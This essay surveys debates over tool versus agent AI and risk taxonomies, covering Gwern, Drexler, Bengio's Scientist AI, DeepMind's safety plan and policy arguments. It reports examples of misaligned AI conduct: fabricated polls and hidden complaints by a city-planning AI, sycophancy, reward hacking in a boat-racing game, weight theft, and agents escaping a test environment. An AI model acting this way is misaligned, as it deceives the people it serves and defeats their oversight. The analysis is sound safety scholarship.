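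In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen accepted for the sake of argument that a tool AI might be safe, and asked whether anyone would keep using it. Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tools because they are more useful and learn better.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction *f* of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/*f* times as fast. Suppose the retailer's system takes one minute to prepare an order and a clerk takes nine minutes to approve it. Even an infinitely fast system would only cut the total from ten minutes to nine, whereas removing the clerk would cut it to one. As the AI gets faster, the clerk accounts for a larger share of the total time.

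Gwern's best evidence comes from chess. In the 1990s, grandmasters playing with computer help chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the machine suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app. A person can remain officially in charge while this happens, like the Roman master in Wiener's example.

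The argument about learning is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. For example, a system might have to find a boundary on a line using points labeled by which side they fall on. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the line takes roughly a thousand points if they arrive at random, but only about ten if the system chooses each one to halve the remaining stretch. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human Go players and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

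Gwern adds a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it is about performance, not safety. The learning argument also uses "action" so broadly that choosing which part of a picture to examine counts. A system could choose its own training examples and still leave every purchase to a clerk. The economic argument is therefore much better evidence than the learning argument that people will let AI systems act in the world.

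He also shows that Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, affects the world. Millions of drivers follow it and similar apps, and their choices change the traffic that the apps predict. If each driver gets the fastest individual route, everyone can end up travelling more slowly. This congestion is a structural risk that arises even though every driver is free to refuse the advice and no program is pursuing a goal against anybody.

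### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached the opposite conclusion about what would succeed. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes a large collection of AI services in place of a single agent. Each service does a bounded job with a fixed amount of time and resources, then stops. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another test their strength, and a third estimate the cost, while people choose among the results.

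Drexler thought AI could improve itself in this way too. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as producing data, designing networks and testing them. Companies could automate each task and speed up the whole field without any system rewriting itself. The general intelligence would belong to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services. He accepted that some services could be agents, as long as their tasks were limited. Developers could also have separately built services check one another's work, since it would be hard for them to collude. Gwern, who lists the report among his further reading, summarises it as predicting that narrow tools will win despite the advantages of agency.

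However, a customer who wants a bridge may not want to manage forty services. Somebody will sell a system that manages them, and that system will look much more like an agent. Bounded services can also together cause gradual disempowerment, even if each stays within its limits.

### From text predictors to agents

The first widely used general AI systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. They were not given tasks to carry out in the world, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply to users. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a discussion from April 2023, one reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this but thought Gwern's view was winning out because companies were rushing to turn the models into agents. Another noted that safety researchers had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to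 show how hard it is to give a machine a common-sense goal, yet ChatGPT usually understood what people meant. Yudkowsky's institute had expected AI systems to cause much more trouble by taking instructions literally.

Tallinn's "master" program had appeared a few days earlier, on 30 March 2023, when the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before. Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into steps, carried out the steps, fed the results back to the model and prompted it for the next action. It often got stuck, but such a loop had proved easy to write, as Tallinn had predicted, and had tempted more people than Karnofsky had expected.

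Large companies soon sold better versions. Willison recorded that Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released its Codex command-line program in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. All three can read and write files and run commands on the user's computer. Willison was a little surprised by how important such programs had become.

These products turned Karnofsky's distinction into a setting, so the same model could be used as a tool or as an agent. Codex launched with one mode that proposed every change and waited for approval, another that edited files but asked before running commands, and a third that did both without asking. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, had already described autonomy as a scale from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Most coding agents are closest to Bostrom's genies, since they finish a task and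 wait for another.

Users tend to give up approving each step, as Gwern would predict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching for trouble, which is weaker control than Karnofsky wanted but stronger than approving every action without checking it.

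None of the forecasters was right about everything. Karnofsky was right that programmers could easily switch between reporting and acting, but wrong to expect a readable list of options with a score beside each. A language model computes its answer from billions of numbers, and developers train it partly on how people rate its answers, which is close to the rule for summaries that worried Armstrong. Gwern was right about the demand for agents, and from 2024 companies relied more and more on reinforcement learning to improve their models. But the models had first gained a wide range of abilities by predicting text, without acting on anything. Gwern later wrote that he had considered the danger of a tool containing something like an agent mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model that only predicted text, could imitate one.

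General models, which learned translation, programming and law from the same training, have mostly displaced the separate specialists Drexler expected. He was more accurate about how people would use AI, since companies often give an agent a bounded task and have it pass parts of the work to other agents. DeepMind's AlphaFold is an excellent narrow tool and an almost perfect example of what Karnofsky had in mind. It predicts the shapes of proteins and marks how confident it is in each part. Biologists can test its predictions in the laboratory, although Yudkowsky suspected that people could not check this kind of work for themselves.

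### Bengio's Scientist AI

Some researchers now want to build tools deliberately, because companies will otherwise build agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed one such tool, which they call Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with a probability. Developers would train it to explain what people write rather than imitate or please them. If somebody writes on a web page that a medicine works, the system treats the fact that they wrote it as evidence, and their wish to sell the medicine may be part of the explanation.

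The system also keeps several theories in play. To estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, it takes the probability of harm under each theory, multiplies it by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent wants to pay a supplier a year in advance. The data make it 95 per cent likely that the supplier is sound, in which case the chance of a serious loss is 1 per cent. There is a 5 per cent chance that the supplier is nearly bankrupt, in which case it is 60 per cent. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4 per cent. If the retailer accepts risks of up to 2 per cent, the system blocks the payment. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

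Bengio and his colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail of this kind around agents, as well as for scientific research and for studying whether anyone can build safe agents. The guardrail would not have to determine whether an agent was hostile, badly trained or mistaken, but it would need a good definition of harm, and slow harms are difficult to define. For example, it might allow each order that weakens the retailer's staff a little.

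The old objections apply here too. Predictions can change what they predict, as the patient's did, so a system might in principle favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposal is to ask the system about an imagined world in which nobody sees the prediction, and to train it towards the one correct probability, so that it cannot choose answers for their effects. This works in theory, but a real network only approximates the correct probability, and nobody has shown at large scale that the errors would be harmless. Tallinn's objection is harder to answer with a design. Anyone who owned a Scientist AI could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could turn it into an agent, and that preventing this requires rules as well as engineering.

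### Campaigns for tool AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to make such rules. In 2024 its president at the time, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued that countries should compete to build useful tool AI rather than race towards AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also co-founded the institute, developed the policy in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). "Tool" has also become a political slogan, but Aguirre gives it a fairly exact meaning. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while a system with only one or two of these can be very useful and still leave people in control.

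He proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, so that an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Systems that are narrow, weak or passive would face a lighter burden. He would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. Liability responds directly to Gwern's economic argument, because the risk of an expensive lawsuit makes the clerk's nine minutes relatively cheap. The cap is cruder. It would apply to a huge Scientist AI as well as to an agent, and better software keeps increasing what a developer can do with the same computing power.

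Critics also doubt that governments could enforce such limits, since a country or company that broke them might gain a large advantage. Aguirre replies that an AGI nobody can control gives its owner no advantage, and that advanced chips are expensive, made by very few manufacturers and fairly easy to track. His first reply is persuasive for a machine that would seize power, but less so for an agent that is merely unreliable, since companies already accept some unreliability in exchange for speed. Tallinn, who also co-founded the institute, warned Karnofsky in 2011 that competing groups would try to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

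## Risk categories built on who has bad intent

Aguirre judges an AI system by how autonomous, general and intelligent it is. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead sorts risks largely by who has bad intent. The plan is for AI that performs at least as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity, and it describes four areas of risk.

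| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | "The user is an adversary" | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | "The AI is an adversary" | An AI gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human checks |
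| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The world is complex | An AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | People gradually hand over political and economic responsibilities to AI |

The wording for misalignment describes part of Shah and colleagues' plan, although it is the kind that Jack Clark mocked with his "car as an adversary". To prevent misuse, they would test whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if so, restrict who can use them, train the model to refuse harmful requests and protect it from theft. They would address misalignment first by trying to train the model well, for example by having two copies point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case that fails, they would also treat the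 model as an "untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring what it does, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy. Developers can take these precautions without knowing whether the model has bad aims, because the adversary is a planning assumption.

### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly, to cover more than deceit. In a footnote, they include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, one that training has taught to believe honestly that a harmful action is good, and one that doesn't try to hide what it does. Their fuller definition replaces knowledge with "intrinsic reasons", meaning causes of harm in the AI or its training that the AI could in principle predict. If an AI makes a joke about death to someone without having been told that the person is at a funeral, the cause is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

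Their examples of misalignment include a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often and an assistant that flatters its users. In one experiment, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80 per cent of the time. A more alarming example is an AI city planner whose goal is to give every neighbourhood the same layout. It fabricates polls and hides complaints on the grounds that people would agree "if they knew better".

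The city planner is plainly working against the people it serves, but the loan system isn't opposing anyone. The retailer's purchasing system would also count as misaligned because the problem came from its training, even though it hid nothing. The definition therefore covers partly aligned systems that the label "adversary" describes badly.

### What the plan leaves out

Shah and colleagues address only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work for AI too. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop an attacker should also stop an accident. Developers can keep AI out of situations where one error would be disastrous, check its actions before they take effect, and introduce it in stages. The two main exceptions they see are AI that invents a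 dangerous technology without recognising the danger and military AI that competing countries deploy despite the risks.

The paper leaves out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create alone. It adds that better alignment techniques would still help, since a government can only require AI systems to behave in a certain way if developers know how to make them do so.

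They also anticipate the objection that the four areas divide risks badly. They write that the areas group problems with similar remedies and are "not a categorization"; the areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and developers would then need remedies for both misuse and misalignment. They call technical work only half of the picture and say that governance may matter more.

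This is a fair defence of a company's research plan, since the engineers who stop hackers from stealing a model can't also redesign the labour market. But sorting problems by what a developer can do about them leaves someone else to deal with nearly all the harm that involves no adversary, and the paper doesn't say who.

One of the reasons for leaving out structural risks is also weak. Shah and colleagues say these risks develop slowly enough that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them, but time helps only if people notice the problem and can agree on what to do. Wiener's bottle manufacturer had six months to stop production but didn't know he needed to.

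### The last step before a harm

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, had criticised a simpler division six years earlier. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. People then propose to deter the attacker or train the engineer better, and overlook the earlier causes.

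Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. European railway timetables were so tightly interlocked that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. They acknowledge that historians still argue about the railways' role. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

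AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI weapons.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple malfunction. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that braking too readily would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

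Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their alternative a structural perspective. It assumes that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. They want historians and social scientists to join the engineers working on AI policy, and countries to develop shared norms and institutions.

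The 2025 paper cites this argument but uses it more narrowly. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if correcting one person or one system would not have prevented it. The Uber crash doesn't meet that definition, because leaving the brake on would have prevented it. But the crash did have structural causes, because another team under the same pressure would have had the same reason to switch the brake off. The narrower definition therefore excludes one of the best examples in the original argument.

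*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains how this confusion arises. It treats structure as a perspective people can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, rather than a separate class of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or to set structural risks aside while working on the others. For example, a company that shortens its safety tests to launch before a rival makes misalignment more likely, and the race is part of the cause. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such races can undo one developer's caution, but treat them as a matter for governance.

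### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the division between accidents and misuse more bluntly in a short post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He said that most of the risk AI poses to human survival is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm will fall on others. He argues that the word "accident" excuses these companies, though they should have known better and some almost certainly did, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. In his view, almost nobody wants that, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

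Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the term that sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but replied that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when they have incentives to be less careful.

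Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the distinction because newcomers need it. When he warns that an AI might kill everyone, people often assume he means that somebody will order it to, even after he repeatedly explains that he doesn't. He wanted a way to separate disasters that an AI's makers intend from those they don't. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries fight a war with AI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, both systems may have done what their generals wanted, without either side being a villain.

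Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to using the two words as the only options. Both he and Shah had a point, because calling a harm an "accident" can excuse a company that ignored an obvious danger, and calling it "structural" can excuse everyone involved.

A reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested a finer scale from the law. People may intend a harm, know that it will be a side effect, know that it might be one, fail to see a risk they should have seen, or cause a harm that nobody could have expected. If Uber's engineers knew that switching off the brake made a crash more likely, they would be "reckless" in legal terms. This scale covers the many cases between malice and innocent mistake, but it grades individuals and doesn't explain why so many of them took the same risk.

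The DeepMind paper drops the word "accident" and makes room for structural risks, which answers part of the objection. But it has no clear place for a reckless developer, because it defines both misuse and misalignment as harm *against* the developer's intent. If a company releases a system that it knows may be dangerous, and changing that one company's behaviour would have prevented the harm, the risk is not structural under the paper's definition either. A company that deliberately used its own AI to seize power would be hard to place for the same reason, although the paper's discussion of misuse warns that AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it.

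### When one defence weakens another

Defences against a hostile AI can conflict with defences against a hostile user. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) begin with the familiar argument that a very capable misaligned system would have reason to take power from people. They then consider a system that does exactly what its operators want. If it is powerful enough, its operators could use it to dominate everyone else, much as Karnofsky feared that a greedy owner would use a tool AI. They would need the system to carry out a long plan reliably, so successful alignment makes some kinds of misuse possible.

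Current training methods show how this could happen. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers usually want it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users can often get round it with cleverly worded requests, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo it cheaply.

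Preventing misuse conflicts most with preventing misalignment over corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Arbital's ideal AI would want its off switch to exist, and a corrigible AI would also accept new goals. But it might accept them from a dictator or a thief as readily as from its makers. Suppose a manager at a retailer tells its purchasing system to fix prices secretly with a competitor. A system that refuses is resisting misuse, but it is also overruling the person in charge of it, as people fear a misaligned system would.

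Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think developers must always choose between risking misuse and risking misalignment. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to be a reliable weapon. Another might help with a single catastrophic attack and still be liable to turn on its operators. A system that adapts when its operators change their minds is also easier to misuse, while one that doesn't may gradually become misaligned.

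Some measures reduce both dangers. A model that behaves the same way under unusual or hostile requests is harder to trick and less likely to go wrong on its own. Slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm should also help with both. The paper calls its conclusion speculative, since it examines only a few techniques and discusses systems far more capable than people. Part of the conclusion applies to any technology, because a bank robber, like any other driver, needs a car that starts. The point about corrigibility is more specific to AI, because it concerns whom a system should obey.

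It also exposes a difficulty in grouping remedies by adversary. When a scenario combines misuse and misalignment, Shah and colleagues expect the remedies for both to be useful, though they say some combinations may need their own remedies. They want models to refuse harmful requests, and they also suggest design choices that give users more control. These aims are compatible when the user means well, but giving more control to a user with bad intent can reduce protection for everyone else.

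### Two official lists

International bodies have drawn up lists of risks that depend less on identifying an adversary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use closely matches DeepMind's category of misuse. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, but also loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report thus uses a word for a tool breaking down to describe the outcome that people who see AI as an adversary fear most.

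In this scheme, systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including the danger that people who rely on AI will lose skills or stop questioning its answers. These harms can occur without a hostile user, a hostile machine or even a fault. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind set such harms aside, while Bengio and colleagues review the evidence on them at length. But the 2026 edition of their report was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. It would therefore give less attention to the biased loan system that Shah and colleagues count as misaligned.

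The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to comply with part of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers only the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would come from about five to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first three mostly concern people with bad intentions, but the first also covers accidents. The code's glossary defines "insider threats" to include hostile operations by AI models.

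The rest of the code is broader because it lists the sources of a risk separately from the harm. The sources include misalignment, unreliability, the use of a model for unsuitable tasks, and collusion, poor coordination or conflict between AI systems. A company can trace one harm to several sources without having to identify an adversary. Companies must also look for risks beyond the four, and the European Commission's examples include threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

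The international review covers harm without an adversary most fully, since it gives such harm its own category. The European code relies more on companies, which must find these risks in their own products. It also uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A biological attack can therefore be a systemic risk under the code, but the code would probably not cover thousands of retailers overspending because they all use the same kind of ordinary purchasing software.

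## Tool and creature in politics and law

Politicians who vote on rules for AI usually hear much simpler descriptions of it than those in the European code. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee to think of the company's GPT-4 model as "a tool, not a creature". In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic told a conference in Berkeley that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Altman asked for a stricter law than Clark did, even though he had described the model as a tool.

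### What Altman wanted

Altman's remark answered a question about jobs, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), a rush record of the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman replied that people had a great deal of control over GPT-4 and that it was good at tasks, not jobs. He expected it to eliminate some jobs and create better ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist also testifying, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that his industry would cause significant harm to the world.

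He therefore used the word "tool" to reassure senators about employment, and only about GPT-4. He agreed that "very powerful systems" would change the landscape. In his opening statement, he had suggested that the government might require licences and tests before companies could develop or release models above a certain level of capability. That suggestion is consistent with calling GPT-4 a tool, since governments already license dangerous equipment.

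Christina Montgomery of IBM shared this view of AI but reached a different conclusion. She told the senators that AI was "just a tool" and that tools can serve different purposes, so Congress should regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules and impact assessments for the riskiest uses, and a guarantee that people would know when they were dealing with an AI system. Her plan would not require a licence to build a model, while Altman's might require a company to have one before anybody had used the model.

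Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He wanted safety evaluations before release, similar to clinical trials. Of the three, only Altman and Montgomery called AI a tool, but Altman's policy views were closer to Marcus's than to Montgomery's.

### What Clark wanted

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the published text of his speech, Clark (2025) compares people facing AI to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark says that with AI, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend huge sums to convince them that these are just tools. He argues that developers grow these systems without fully understanding them, and that the systems are beginning to help build their successors. He adds that Anthropic's latest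 model had shown many more signs of situational awareness in tests, and compares this to a hammer coming off a factory line and saying that it is a hammer.

After the speech, someone asked Clark whether his case depended on AI systems being truly self-aware, and he answered that this was "not load-bearing at all". Whether a model is only acting like a person or has some awareness, he said, something is happening inside it that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict, and his fears and policy ideas rest on that. His argument is about predictability, even though the word "creature" suggests a mind. It would apply equally to a chemical plant that kept doing things its engineers could not explain.

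The danger in one of Clark's best examples is also easy to see without imagining anything alive. In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. It was supposed to win races, but its training rewarded points, and it learned to score by circling forever, hitting the same targets, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model trained on a confusing score for being helpful. Both optimize a proxy for what their designers wanted.

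Clark wants people to make peace with his creature, tame it and live with it rather than treat it as an enemy, and he is optimistic that developers can align it. His policy requests were also modest. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to children and to mental health, and publish details of misaligned systems. A company could meet all these demands and still build whatever it liked, whereas a licensing system would let a government stop it. But Clark expected a crisis that would let politicians take more drastic measures, and he wanted the disclosure rules in place by then.

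Clark's earlier joke about Ford and the "car as an adversary" reads differently in light of this speech. If an AI company publishes such a phrase, either it has chosen its words badly or its product is not much like a car, and by October 2025 Clark plainly believed the latter.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", responded by accusing Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to their own advantage, for example by supporting expensive tests that small rivals cannot afford. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. In his account, Sacks thought the predictions of doom and mass unemployment had been wrong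 and that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market. Clark thought it was too early to conclude this, because AI might learn to improve itself.

But a company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it, so sincerity doesn't disprove the charge. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but considers the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. A more useful test is which companies each rule would hinder. Licences for powerful models would make it harder for new companies to compete, whereas Clark's disclosure rules would mostly burden companies that already have large platforms. Sacks's accusation therefore fits what Altman proposed in 2023 better than what Clark proposed in this speech. A company that wanted to keep rivals out could argue for licences whether it described its product as a dangerous tool or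 an untamed creature.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers whom Toner cited, gave the tool view its fullest defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation.

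Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, a more capable AI system gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and then it uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on aligning the system to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. Companies can give a system only the access it needs, monitor and audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Like Gwern, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will go on approving every action, because the approver either starts approving without checking or loses business to a less careful competitor.

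Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, no such measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

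Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a system with Bostrom's paperclip goal in charge of anything important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with a factory. They think agents trained like the racing boat would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They regard a system that only pretends to be aligned as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine its internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

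Two of the most prominent defenders of the tool view worry less about a hostile AI than about inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, which arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. This is evidence against the idea that a tool view must hide structural risk. But they treat AI as an amplifier of what people already want, so they say much less about systems that learn aims nobody wanted.

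Their policy differs sharply from Altman's. Containing a superintelligence would require governments to keep powerful models in few hands, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should protect people from one another by preventing power from concentrating, which often means making AI more widely available. They therefore reject limits on who may have powerful models, and they regard licensing developers as a restriction on freedom that a government has to justify to people who don't share its fears. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They do support transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Their position on transparency is close to Clark's, even though he thinks people who see AI as a tool are deceiving themselves.

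Opponents of regulation can't use the essay against every AI law. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

### The reply from AI Futures

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". The group disagrees mainly about speed. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, until it can do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

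The group also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals are slow to adopt complicated prediction software. But according to one study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having formally decided to adopt it. The doctors did not wait for anyone to test it on minor work first, which weakens the argument about the paperclip robot, because that argument assumes organisations will run such tests before relying on a system for anything serious.

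The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from computer security to discuss control: a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore restrict access to their files and also try to make sure that their own employees are not working for the other side. The group accepts that restrictions and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never becomes much more capable. Beyond that level, the group thinks developers need an AI that does not want to defeat the controls. This is the adversary framing, but like Yudkowsky's, it leads to a plan to avoid creating an adversary.

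The group's objection to the word "speculative" is persuasive. Forecasts of nuclear war are no firmer than forecasts of AI disaster. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. In early 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. Research might one day show that a risk is zero, which is a good reason to do the research but not to assume its result. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend the research, and they never explicitly tell governments to ignore the risk.

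Each side could find some support in the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Narayanan and Kapoor had relied on tests to catch bad behaviour before anyone trusted a system, and this harm happened during testing. But California alleged poor isolation and poor monitoring, and Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to improve both safeguards.

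Someone can reject the tool view and still agree with the policies its supporters propose. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy because AI is abnormal. According to the essay, if attackers are about to become far more capable, it would be too dangerous for Western countries to slow down their own defences.

### A chart with two camps

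In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, as they founded a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses a chart with two axes. One shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow that transformation, such as regulation, professional norms and the habits of organisations.

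One camp expects superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. It includes many chief executives of AI companies but also some of the industry's strongest critics, who mainly want to slow the improvement of AI. The other camp treats existing institutions as fixed and insists that AI adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, the first camp predicts that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people can speed up the trials.

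Their position is not simply a compromise between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as a creature. None of their four founding theses uses either word, and they describe alignment as one part of "a broad portfolio of defenses". They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

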